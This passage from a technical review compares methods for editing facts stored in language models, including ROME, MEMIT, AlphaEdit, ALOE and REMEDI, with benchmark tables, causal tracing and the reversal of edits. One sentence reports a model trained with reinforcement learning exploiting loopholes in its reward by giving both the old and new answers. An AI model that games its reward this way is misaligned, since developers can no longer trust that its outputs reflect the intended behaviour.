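They call this a covariance trap, because $C^{-1}$ magnifies differences along directions in which keys rarely vary. In the two-dimensional example, lowering the second entry of the key by 0.3 reduces the edit's share by 24 points with $C$ and 15 with the identity. Lowering the first entry by 0.3 reduces it by only 6 points with $C$ and again by 15 with the identity. So $C$ makes an edit more sensitive to some changes in wording and less sensitive to others. The measured deviations suggest that the increase in sensitivity was the larger effect in these experiments. In the formula for joint edits,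 unlike in ROME's, the overall size of $C$ also matters, so replacing $C$ with the identity changes both how strong the edit is and which keys trigger it.

The comparison is fairly reassuring for ROME. If changes of format move a single edit about as much as a joint one, the deviation is less than a third of what a single edit tolerates. But the two lengths are only roughly comparable, because a mismatch in a rank-one update always weakens or strengthens the same vector $d$, which may do more harm than random noise of equal length.

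Liu and colleagues then combined the identity matrix with values trained on several prompt formats. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on instructions about the edited facts from 75.5% to 86.7%, and on reworded instructions from 52.8% to 63.8%. Accuracy on other facts was almost unchanged (63.3%, against 63.8% for the older joint method and 64.3% without edits). They argue that $C$ is unnecessary for protecting other subjects because keys of different subjects are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. That may be true of typical pairs, but a test on similar subjects, such as two Seattle landmarks, would be more convincing because neighbourhood damage comes from pairs whose keys are more alike.

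### A trigger with a threshold

One could also replace ROME's linear share with a learned switch. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, do this inside one MLP layer. For a single edit, their layer returns

$$Wk + g(k)\,u, \qquad g(k) = \phi\left(\alpha\left(\frac{a \cdot k}{\lVert k \rVert} - \tau\right)\right)$$

The vector $u$ carries the new fact, and the vector $a$, called an address, determines where it applies. The function $\phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is exactly 0 for keys that match poorly. Dividing by the length of $k$ means only its direction matters. Under ROME, a neighbour with a 36% match receives 36% of the edit, whereas with a suitable threshold $\tau$ it would receive none.

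Li and colleagues train the address on rewordings, on unrelated prompts, and on prompts about the same subject with a different relation. The last group requires ALOE's gate to separate relations. No gate at "le" can do that, so ALOE's has to respond at a later token, once the model has processed the relation.

In tests with 839 to 1,301 edits at once, on three benchmarks and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ALOE produced the new answer on 95.5 to 99.9% of the original prompts. It left outputs unchanged on 98.1 to 100% of unrelated prompts, but gave the new answer on only 21.7 to 47.2% of rewordings. These scores require an exact match, so they are not comparable with ROME's 96.4% on CounterFact.

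Most of the missed rewordings fail because the gate barely opens for them. On 256 CounterFact cases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it opened to 0.86 on average for the original prompts and to 0.057 for rewordings. Setting the thresholds protected other prompts, and without this step locality fell by 96.5 points. But a threshold can only exclude prompts, so it can't make the address match a rewording that training didn't cover. SAKE's distance threshold has the same weakness, even though ALOE places its trigger in the middle of the network.

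ALOE is also less simple than ROME because it adds two vectors and a gate to the layer for each fact. Its storage and computation therefore grow with the number of edits, whereas ROME leaves the matrix the same size.

### Damage from one edit and from thousands

A person can switch off a subject vector when it isn't needed, but a weight edit applies to every input. Even one edit can make a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Holmov and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A single ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to more than a million in extreme cases. The average rose only from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama 3.2 and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't measure this damage.

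An edit may go this wrong because the denominator of $\Lambda$ is close to zero. This can happen if a program uses the averaged key in the row vector but the bare prompt's key elsewhere in the formula. In the two-dimensional example, a bare key of $(1, -0.15)$ reduces the denominator from 1.25 to 0.1 and makes the update about 14 times as large. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that trace the collapse of edited models to ROME's use of two types of key.

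Small leaks also add up over many edits. After $T$ edits, the matrix returns for the key $k_e$ of one edited subject

$$Wk_e + \sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i(k_e)\,d_i$$

The term with $i = e$ is the intended edit for this subject, and all the others are noise. The amount of noise depends on the shares $s_i(k_e)$ and on how closely the vectors $d_i$ align. Suppose that 3,000 other edits each add 1% of a vector of length 1. Their sum has length $0.01 \times \sqrt{3000} \approx 0.55$ if the vectors are all orthogonal, and 30 if they all point the same way.

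Cao and colleagues observed this build-up while making 3,000 CounterFact edits one after another. Success fell slowly at first and then steeply once the noise passed a certain level. The scores below are for GPT-2 XL and require the right answer to be the model's top prediction. (ROME, which its creators designed for single edits, was down to an efficacy of 0.5%.)

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
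|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 25.7 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 85.9 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| DeltaEdit | 93.8 | 54.4 | 53.3 |

AlphaEdit reduces the shares by restricting the row vectors to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. DeltaEdit keeps this restriction and also constrains the vectors $d_i$. When the noise from earlier edits is high for a new subject, it searches for the new value only in directions nearly orthogonal to those of the earlier edits. This improved efficacy and generalisation but hardly changed specificity. The extra constraint mainly stops edits from disturbing one another and protects unedited facts less.

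### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

A weight edit lasts only while the surrounding weights remain compatible with it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) inserted facts with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated reasoning questions. They did not test ROME. The table gives efficacy after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE. LoRA and DoRA train a small number of added parameters.

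| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) | After DoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

The loss varies greatly with the model and the editing method. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J, but in GPT-2 XL it brought their efficacy close to the 22% that Meng and colleagues measured on zsRE without any edit. MEMIT's edits in GPT-2 XL survived full fine-tuning.

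Fine-tuning can remove an edit without restoring the original fact. In one example, an edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model gave London.

An edit also depends on the layers it doesn't change. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that 1,000 AlphaEdit edits had not changed. Efficacy on CounterFact fell from 100% to 60.3%, even though the edited matrices stayed the same. The layers before the edited ones produce the key, and the layers after them turn the new value into an answer, so training either group can break the edit. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the edited layers, efficacy fell to 57.8%. They also report 90.6% efficacy after training all layers, but another of their tables gives 49 to 57% for what seems to be the same setting.

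### Finding and undoing an edit

An engineer who has kept the two vectors of a ROME edit can recover the original matrix by subtracting their product. Someone who receives only the edited model has neither the vectors nor the original weights, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the edit can often be identified from the edited matrix.

Their method for undoing an edit uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

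$$\hat W = \sigma_1 u_1 w_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 w_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

ROME's update is a rank-one matrix, so if it is large enough, it should appear among the first terms. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the first term had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with those of the update. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 (8B), where the edit was spread over several terms. Youssef and colleagues then removed the first few terms for 310 ROME edits in each model and checked whether the model predicted the same next word as before the edit.

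| Model | Restored after removing one term (%) | Best result with up to 15 terms removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 31.9 | 62.9 |

These results fit the strong signal that Holmov and colleagues found at the edited layer of GPT-2 XL. An update that dominates the matrix is easy to remove and also more likely to disturb other text. The number of terms to remove differs between models, and someone who doesn't know the original answer can't easily tell when to stop.

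Youssef and colleagues can also recover the object that an edit makes the model produce. They replace the prompt with five meaningless tokens, insert one edited matrix after another, and train other weights in a single layer until the model produces the object from each edit. After training on 600 edits, the model produced the new object for 91 to 99% of unseen edits, and for 87% or more when the relation was also new. The method can recover "Paris" without being given the edit's subject, the Space Needle. An investigator still has to search for prompts that trigger the edit to identify its subject.

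## How the choice of token and layer changes the result

ROME and most of its successors edit MLP layers in the early or middle part of the network, using the key at the last subject token. The usual argument for this place has two premises:

1. Causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact.
2. The best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

The argument for editing the middle MLP layers at the last subject token assumes that causal tracing points there and that one should edit where it points. Both assumptions are open to doubt, but the conclusion could still be right without them, and one can test it directly by making the same edit at other tokens and layers.

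### What causal tracing measures

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally while a program saves every hidden state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the input embeddings of "Space", "Need" and "le", which largely obscures which building the prompt is about. The third run starts with the same noise, but the program restores the clean state at one token and one layer before the computation continues. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored state carries information that the model uses for its answer.

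Write $P$ for probabilities in the clean run and $P_*$ for those in the corrupted run. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P(o^c) - P_*(o^c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect of } h_i^{(l)} = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}(o^c) - P_*(o^c)$$

where $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}$ belongs to the run with the clean state restored at token $i$ and layer $l$. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J. Noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, a total effect of 92.2 percentage points.

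Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run, and corrupting the subject tokens lowered this by an average of 18.6 points (the total effect). Restoring the clean state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, just under half of the drop. States at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, called the late site, were also influential.

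They then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer did almost nothing, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention was more important, with the largest effect around layer 32.

In a further test, they restored a clean state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the state at an early layer now had little effect, while restoring it at a later layer worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the middle MLPs do something essential with the subject's name, such as retrieving facts about the subject.

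A strong effect at a state is not enough reason to edit there. Restoring the final state at the last token always recovers the whole effect, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. If the size of the effect determined the best place to edit, everyone should edit the final state, as SAKE does. The preference for "le" therefore depends on the interpretation that the model recalls the fact there and only passes it on at the late site.

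Restoring the state at "le" after layer 15 also doesn't identify the layer whose weights hold the fact, because that state contains the sum of what all earlier layers have added. The MLP tests narrow this down, but they use a window of ten layers, so they can't single one out. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing can identify a region to edit but gives no reason to prefer one layer within it.

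Individual facts also differ from the average. When Meng and colleagues traced the fact of who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, it was "Mitsubishi". The last subject token had little influence in either case.

### ROME at every token and layer

Meng and colleagues tested the conclusion directly by repeating ROME edits in GPT-2 XL at different combinations of token and layer, each time taking the key from the chosen token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalisation highest at layer 18. At earlier or later tokens, generalisation, specificity or both were poor. They plotted the results without giving the numbers, so it is hard to say how much worse the other places were.

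The sweep isolates the choice of token better than any other experiment discussed here. It uses the same method and type of matrix throughout and varies only the token and the layer, so the effect of each can be compared while the other is held fixed.

The importance of the last subject token makes sense even without causal tracing. A token's state depends only on the text up to that point, so the choice of token determines which prompts share a key:

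| Token that supplies the key | Prompts with the same or a similar key | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Space" | Prompts that begin with "The Space", including those about the Space Shuttle | Facts about other subjects change |
| "le" | Prompts about the Space Needle, whatever they ask | Other facts about the Space Needle change |
| "of" | Prompts that end in "is in the city of" | Pike Place Market moves to Paris |

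An edit at "of" can also fail when the prompt is reworded. The prompt "To go up the Space Needle, tourists first travel to" ends in "to" instead, so its last token may produce quite a different key.

The best token for an edit may differ from the one that tracing finds. In tracing, "Mitsubishi" was decisive for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, but an edit there would also affect Mitsubishi Motors, because the text up to that token is the same for both companies. An edit at "Electric" can distinguish them.

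### Editing late attention

If the late site only passes on an answer that the model has already recalled, an edit there should work on the original prompt and fail on others. Meng and colleagues tested this by editing GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fine-tuned the attention weights in layer 33, near the centre of the late attention effect, limiting how far each weight could move.

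On the original prompt, the attention edit and ROME both produced "Rome", but their results differed on other prompts. In reply to "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model's output still described the tower as a symbol of France after the attention edit, but as the symbol of Rome after ROME. Given a sentence about what stands across from the tower, the model's answer was the Eiffel Tower itself after the attention edit and St Peter's Basilica after ROME.

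These results fit the idea that late attention repeats an answer without changing the fact behind it, but they are weak evidence for it. Meng and colleagues support the contrast mainly with samples of text. The two edits also differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One fine-tunes attention in a late layer for every token, while the other makes a rank-one change to a middle-layer MLP using the subject's key.

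The editing method may explain as much of the difference in results as the location of the edit. When Meng and colleagues used capped fine-tuning on an early MLP, the model also kept the old answer on more than half of the rewordings in CounterFact. A fairer test would use the same kind of update at both locations.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer

The sweep and the tracing results agree on average, since both favour the middle layers at the last subject token. But the averages can agree even if tracing is no use for individual facts. If tracing peaked at layer 3 for half of the facts and at layer 17 for the rest, but layer 6 were the best place to edit all of them, tracing would give the wrong layer for every fact.

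Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, rather than near layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J.

They measured success with a rewrite score, which gives the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

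$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

If an edit raises "Paris" from 2% to 51%, the score is $0.49/0.98 = 0.5$. The tracing effect is scaled similarly, so 1 means that restoring the clean MLP outputs brought back the full original probability. If the second premise were true, edits should succeed more often in layers where a fact has a strong tracing effect.

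Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

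Almost any layer would do, since the average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The choice of layer seems to explain 94.7% of the variance mainly because edits in the last layer fail. If eight layers had a score of 1 and the ninth had a score of 0, the variance would be $\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.10$, which is about the same as the total variance implied by the regression errors that Hase and colleagues report.

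This also makes the main result less striking. Nearly every edit succeeds once the last layer is excluded, which leaves little variation for causal tracing to predict. Other tasks in the same work provide a better test because success in them depends less on the layer. Two of these tasks are erasing the correct answer and making it more probable. In "tracing reversal", the edit makes the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run. In "fact forcing", the edit makes the model give the correct answer despite the noise, which is very close to what causal tracing does.

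The table gives the share of variance in the rewrite score that each regression explained. The fine-tuning columns are for capped fine-tuning of five adjacent MLP layers.

| Task | ROME, layer only (%) | ROME, layer and tracing (%) | Fine-tuning, layer only (%) | Fine-tuning, layer and tracing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
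| Erase the fact | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Amplify the fact | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Tracing never explains more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variance, even where the layer explains less than half of it. The result for ROME also hardly changed for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with questions from zsRE, and with a tracing method that sets states to zero instead of adding noise. Tracing a fact therefore probably doesn't identify which layer to edit, at least in these two older models.

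### Rewordings, neighbours and the rest of the subject

Efficacy on the original prompt is the easiest to achieve, so the other scores matter more for choosing a layer. For ROME edits that inserted false facts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in the score on rewordings. Some of this must again come from the last layer. Tracing explained another 2.4 percentage points, more than for the original prompt but still too little to be of much practical use. Most of the variation came from differences between facts and prompts that neither the layer nor tracing captured.

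The layer explained only 1.1% of the variance in the score for neighbourhood prompts, which measures how far the new object's probability moves on a neighbour and so differs slightly from CounterFact's specificity. The typical difference between layers was therefore about a tenth of the overall spread, since $\sqrt{0.011} \approx 0.10$. This is probably because ROME's trigger depends on how similar two subjects' keys are, and the keys for Pike Place Market and the Space Needle may be about equally similar across layers.

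To measure how an edit affected the subject's other properties, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model continue prompts such as "The Space Needle is a" and checked how much less predictable these continuations became after the edit. Later layers generally did better on this measure, although earlier layers mostly did better on the others. Averaging all the scores reduced the differences between layers and moved the best layers slightly towards the middle of the network.

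This trade-off is plausible given how recall works. After an early edit, the model still has to retrieve most of its information about the Space Needle, and the changed vector can influence all of that retrieval. A later edit comes after more of the retrieval is complete, so it may leave the tower's other properties unchanged, but it has fewer layers left to affect the answer.

### Why most layers work but the last one fails

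Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising, since each layer depends on the right input from earlier layers. The evidence for this dependence is confusing, because Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that layers can be swapped with little harm, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that they can't.

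However, the failure in the last layer has a simpler explanation. If an edit changes the state at "le" in layer $l$, the final state at the last token $T$ changes by

$$\Delta h_T^{(L)} = \sum_{j=l+1}^{L} \left(\Delta a_T^{(j)} + \Delta m_T^{(j)}\right)$$

The edit can reach the last token only if attention in a later layer carries it there. When $l = L$, there are no later layers, so the sum is zero. ROME's search for a new value then can't change the answer, however long it runs. This failure follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of where GPT-J stores facts.

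An edit at the last token can instead come too early, because later attention layers can bring back the old answer from "le". The best layer to edit therefore depends on the token.

Suppose three attention layers each copy the city from "le" and add 2 logits to its lead. Without an edit, Seattle leads by 6 logits. An edit at "le" makes all later attention layers add to Paris's lead instead. An edit at the last token turns Seattle's lead so far into an equal lead for Paris, but later attention layers still shift the lead toward Seattle.

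| When the edit happens | Edit at "le" | Edit at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Before all three attention layers | Paris leads by 6 | Seattle leads by 6 |
| After the first | Paris leads by 2 | Seattle leads by 2 |
| After the second | Seattle leads by 2 | Paris leads by 2 |
| After all three | Seattle leads by 6 | Paris leads by 6 |

Cao and colleagues found the pattern in the right-hand column when they applied SAKE's map to single layers of GPT-2 XL. The map worked better at later layers. ROME does better than the middle column suggests because it can adjust the strength of its edit. After the second attention layer, Seattle leads by 4 logits, but Paris can still win if the new vector makes the third attention layer add 5 logits to Paris instead of 2. After all three attention layers, no vector at "le" is strong enough to make Paris win.

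This explanation fits the high scores in GPT-J at layers as late as 25, with only three layers left. It also suggests why a late edit might generalise less well. The new vector has to be stronger and relies on fewer attention layers, and a reworded prompt may not use those layers in the same way.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries information while it computes an answer, which is a different question from where to intervene. They accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of the last subject token and that ROME works better there on average, but point out that nobody had tested the choice of token fact by fact, as they did for the choice of layer. The evidence for "le", the last subject token, therefore comes mainly from Meng and colleagues' sweep in GPT-2 XL and from the way keys work.

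### Depth in newer models

Two tests from 2026 compare groups of layers in newer models. Both use fine-tuning instead of a rank-one update. Fine-tuning affects how the model processes every token, so the tests vary the depth of the edit but not the choice of token.

In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) insert facts in two stages. They first fine-tune the second MLP matrix in five neighbouring layers, one fact after another. They then use reinforcement learning to make the model state the new facts in freely written answers. They compared layers on zsRE, with another language model judging the complete answers.

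In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained small additions to the attention weights of Qwen3.5-2B, eight of its 24 layers at a time, with the same number of trainable parameters in each group of layers. They also used zsRE, but checked answers token by token immediately after each edit. The scores in the table are therefore comparable only within a model.

| Model | Layers edited | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
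|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7–11 | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12–16 | 78.1 | 58.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17–21 | 76.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5–9 | 88.6 | 53.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13–17 | 79.6 | 42.6 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23–27 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1–8 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 94.4 |
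| Qwen3.5-2B | 9–16 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17–24 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 |

In all three models, specificity was lowest in the deepest group of layers. Llama-3 answered 38.6% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edits, so it lost about 8 points with the earliest group and 21 with the deepest. Qwen3.5 lost about 18 points between the middle and deepest groups, even though its training objective included the correct answer to the question that measured specificity. Including that answer probably raised all three of Qwen3.5's specificity scores.

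These losses contrast with the tiny effect of depth on neighbours in GPT-J, probably because ROME uses the key at the subject token, while fine-tuning also changes what happens at the last token. Deep in the network, the state at the last token is close to the final answer, so different questions that expect a similar kind of answer may have similar states. A change there can act partly like a fixed bias towards the new answer. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

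Generalisation doesn't change consistently with layer depth. It falls with depth in Llama-3 and rises in Qwen3.5. In the DeepSeek model, the earliest and deepest layer groups score almost the same, and the middle group scores about 10 points lower. Efficacy isn't consistently higher in the early layers either.

Li and colleagues suggest that deep edits in Llama-3 leave the old fact intact in earlier layers, and that this conflict makes the model more likely to exploit loopholes in the reward. When they removed parts of the reward in separate experiments, for example, the model sometimes gave both the old and new answers. If reward loopholes are the main cause, the fall in generalisation depends on the second stage of their method and may not occur with ROME.

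The difference from Qwen3.5 could also come from which weights were edited. Li and colleagues change MLPs, while Shi and colleagues change attention. Choe and colleagues had already found that early attention contributes more to recall in an older Qwen model. Settling this would require applying the same method to both kinds of weights in one model.

Edits to the deepest attention layers generalised best in the Qwen3.5 results, unlike in Meng and colleagues' test of late attention, but the two tests of generalisation are very different. A zsRE rewording asks the same question in slightly different words, while the Eiffel Tower prompts asked what the tower was and what stood near it. An edit that links a kind of question directly to its answer can pass the first test and still fail the second.

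The new results are therefore a reason to avoid the deepest layers when fine-tuning, but they don't establish one best depth for every model. For Qwen3.5, Shi and colleagues find the best balance in the middle group of layers, where the harmonic mean of the three scores is 69.3, compared with 63.1 for the earliest group and 67.3 for the deepest. For Llama-3, the early layers are clearly the better choice if generalisation and specificity matter most.

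### Editing at the last relation token

An edit at the last subject token, "le", also applies to questions about the Space Needle's opening year, and changing the layer can't solve this problem. One alternative is to take the key from the last relation token, the word that completes the relation, which is "of" in the running example.

At "of", the key can depend on both the building and the question. As a simplification, suppose that it is the sum of two parts, one for the subject and one for the relation. The relation part is twice as long, and the parts for different subjects and relations are all at right angles. The key for the edited prompt is then

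$$k_* = k_{\text{Needle}} + 2k_{\text{city}}$$

where $k_{\text{Needle}}$ and $k_{\text{city}}$ have length 1. If a rank-one update uses the identity matrix in place of $C$, another key $k'$ receives the share $(k_* \cdot k')/(k_* \cdot k_*)$ of the edit. For the city of Pike Place Market, this is $4/5$, because the prompt has the same relation. For the Space Needle's opening year it is only $1/5$.

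This is the reverse of what happens at "le". The edit now mostly spares the subject's other facts but affects its neighbours. An engineer can add a further objective to protect the neighbours, such as requiring that the prompt about Pike Place Market receives none of the edit. The shares below are for the smallest row vector that meets each requirement:

| Prompt | No extra objective (%) | City of the market protected (%) | Year of the tower also protected (%) |
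|---|---|---|---|
| City of the Space Needle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| City of Pike Place Market | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening year of the Space Needle | 20 | 56 | 0 |
| Opening year of Pike Place Market | 0 | −44 | −100 |

Protecting the market's city raises the share of the edit that reaches the tower's opening year from 20% to 56%. Protecting both facts makes the edit act on the last row instead, at full strength in the opposite direction. This has to happen if the key is a simple sum, because each share is then also a sum of one number for the subject and one for the relation. If the first share is 1 and the next two are 0, the fourth has to be $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

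Real keys are not simple sums, since the MLP applies a nonlinearity before its second matrix. Some of its hidden units may respond only when a prompt combines the Space Needle with a question about its city, and an edit could use those units as its trigger. How well this works should depend on the layer. Geva and colleagues found that the relation reaches the last position before most of the information about the subject does. The state at "of" may therefore contain little information about which building the prompt mentions in an early layer, while in a late layer it may mostly encode "Seattle", which doesn't distinguish the Space Needle from Pike Place Market.

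Rewording the prompt also causes difficulty. "The Space Needle can be found in" has a different last relation token, and "Which city is home to the Space Needle?" puts the relation before the subject. In this question, the model reaches "city" before the building's name, so the key at "city" can't depend on the name. An edit there would affect the same question about every other building.

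## The published comparisons of the three kinds of edit

Several papers compare an activation edit directly with ROME. Hernandez and colleagues tested REMEDI, which adds a vector at the last subject token, and Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE, which maps the final state. Cao and colleagues then ran SAKE and ROME again, together with their own multi-layer variant of SAKE. All three groups report some advantages over the weight edit, but the methods they compare differ in much more than place:

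| Method | Place of the edit | Examples behind one edit | Trigger in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One MLP matrix | One prompt, with random text in front | Match with the stored key |
| REMEDI | Last subject token | One sentence, plus 5,000 other facts to train the editor | The researchers |
| SAKE | Final state | 100 paraphrases, sometimes with implied facts | Distance between prompts |
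| ActAdd | One layer | One pair of contrasting prompts | SAKE's distance threshold |

### REMEDI against ROME on CounterFact

Hernandez and colleagues compared REMEDI with ROME, fine-tuning and two baselines that change only the prompt. They tested the methods in GPT-J on the 5,000 CounterFact facts held out of REMEDI's training, though they had already used 1,000 of these to choose layer 1 for the edit. The "Prefix" baseline puts the new fact in a sentence before the prompt. "Replace" swaps the subject's name for the name of something that really has the new attribute, such as Harrods for Versace when the edit moves Versace's headquarters to London.

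| Score | REMEDI | ROME | Fine-tuning | Prefix | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 98.2 | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 79.9 |
| Neighbourhood | 100 | 79.1 | 10.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Consistency | 33.6 | 43.0 | 23.5 | 21.6 | 33.0 |
| Fluency | 598.8 | 620.1 | 381.3 | 591.4 | 613.3 |
| Essence | 24.8 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 40.5 | 7.5 |

REMEDI and ROME have almost the same efficacy scores, but the tests differ slightly. REMEDI takes the new attribute from one of CounterFact's rewordings and has to produce the answer on the original prompt, so its 98.2% already involves a change of wording. ROME searches for its new value on the same original prompt it is tested on. However, CounterFact covers only about 34 relations, so the REMEDI editor has seen roughly 150 examples of each if its 5,000 training facts are spread evenly. Hernandez and colleagues report no separate score for rewordings, so REMEDI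 cannot be compared with ROME on generalisation, where ROME reached 99.1% on GPT-J in 2022.

### Where the neighbourhood gap comes from

The largest difference in the table is the 21-point gap between REMEDI and ROME on neighbourhood prompts. Hernandez and colleagues say this score measures how often predictions about similar subjects change. They conclude that ROME changes facts about related subjects about 21% of the time, while REMEDI never does.

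However, the figures for ROME and fine-tuning look like CounterFact's original score, the percentage of neighbourhood prompts on which the model gives the true object a higher probability than the new one. In the 2022 tests on GPT-J, that score was 78.9 for ROME and 10.3 for fine-tuning, almost the same as the 79.1 and 10.6 here. Unedited GPT-J scores only 83.0. If both papers used this definition, ROME lowered the score by about 4 points, and the other 17 of the 21 points missing from a perfect score were missing before the edit.

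REMEDI's 100 makes sense only as a statement that no prediction changed. It can't be a measurement on the same scale, because without an added vector the model answers the prompt about Pike Place Market as before, and CounterFact would score that at about 83.

CounterFact's score doesn't count any change that leaves the true object ahead of the new one, so the corrected figure, a 4-point loss, doesn't mean that ROME disturbs only 4% of neighbours. On the measure used by Cao and colleagues, an edit with no effect scores 100%, and ROME scored 86% on GPT-2 XL and 91% on Llama 2 (7B). A comparable figure for GPT-J would be more useful than either 79.1 or the 4-point loss.

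REMEDI's perfect score comes from the trigger, whichever definition one uses. The prefix baseline also scores 100, because the researchers leave out the prefix when they ask about another subject. Cao and colleagues tested a related method, IKE, which puts 16 worked examples and the new fact before the question. Its specificity was only 17% on GPT-2 XL and 34% on Llama 2, apparently because the examples stayed in the prompt when the question was about something else. Like REMEDI, ROME could get a perfect score with a trigger, if a program loaded the edited matrix only when the text contained "Space Needle" and used the old matrix otherwise.

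A neighbourhood score of 100 also doesn't show whether the model still gets the edited subject's other facts right. When REMEDI was used to insert the new fact that CBS had released the television series *My Name Is Earl*, GPT-J also wrote that the series had run from September 1972 to May 1973, although it began in 2005.

### What the generated text adds

ROME's clearest advantage is in the consistency score, which compares the words in generated text with those in Wikipedia articles about other subjects that share the new attribute. ROME scored 43.0 and REMEDI 33.6. Hernandez and colleagues did not run ROME on the other two models they tested, but REMEDI scored 32 on GPT-2 XL, compared with 41.9 for ROME in the 2022 tests.

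It is less clear that a higher score means a better edit. The "replace" baseline was meant to give a realistic upper limit, because the model writes about a subject it already associates with the attribute. But that baseline scored 33.0, ten points below ROME. Text generated after a ROME edit may therefore use words connected with the new object more often than ordinary text about such subjects does. This would fit the unusually strong signal ROME leaves in the edited layer, though nobody has tested the connection.

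The decoding method, which selects each word of the output, also affects these scores. In a separate breakdown of the REMEDI results, efficacy again averages 98.2%, but fluency averages 486 instead of 598.8 and consistency about 30 instead of 33.6. The decoding method probably explains the difference, since Hernandez and colleagues always took the most probable word in some runs and sampled from the top five in others. Comparisons of generated text should use the same decoding method for every editing method.

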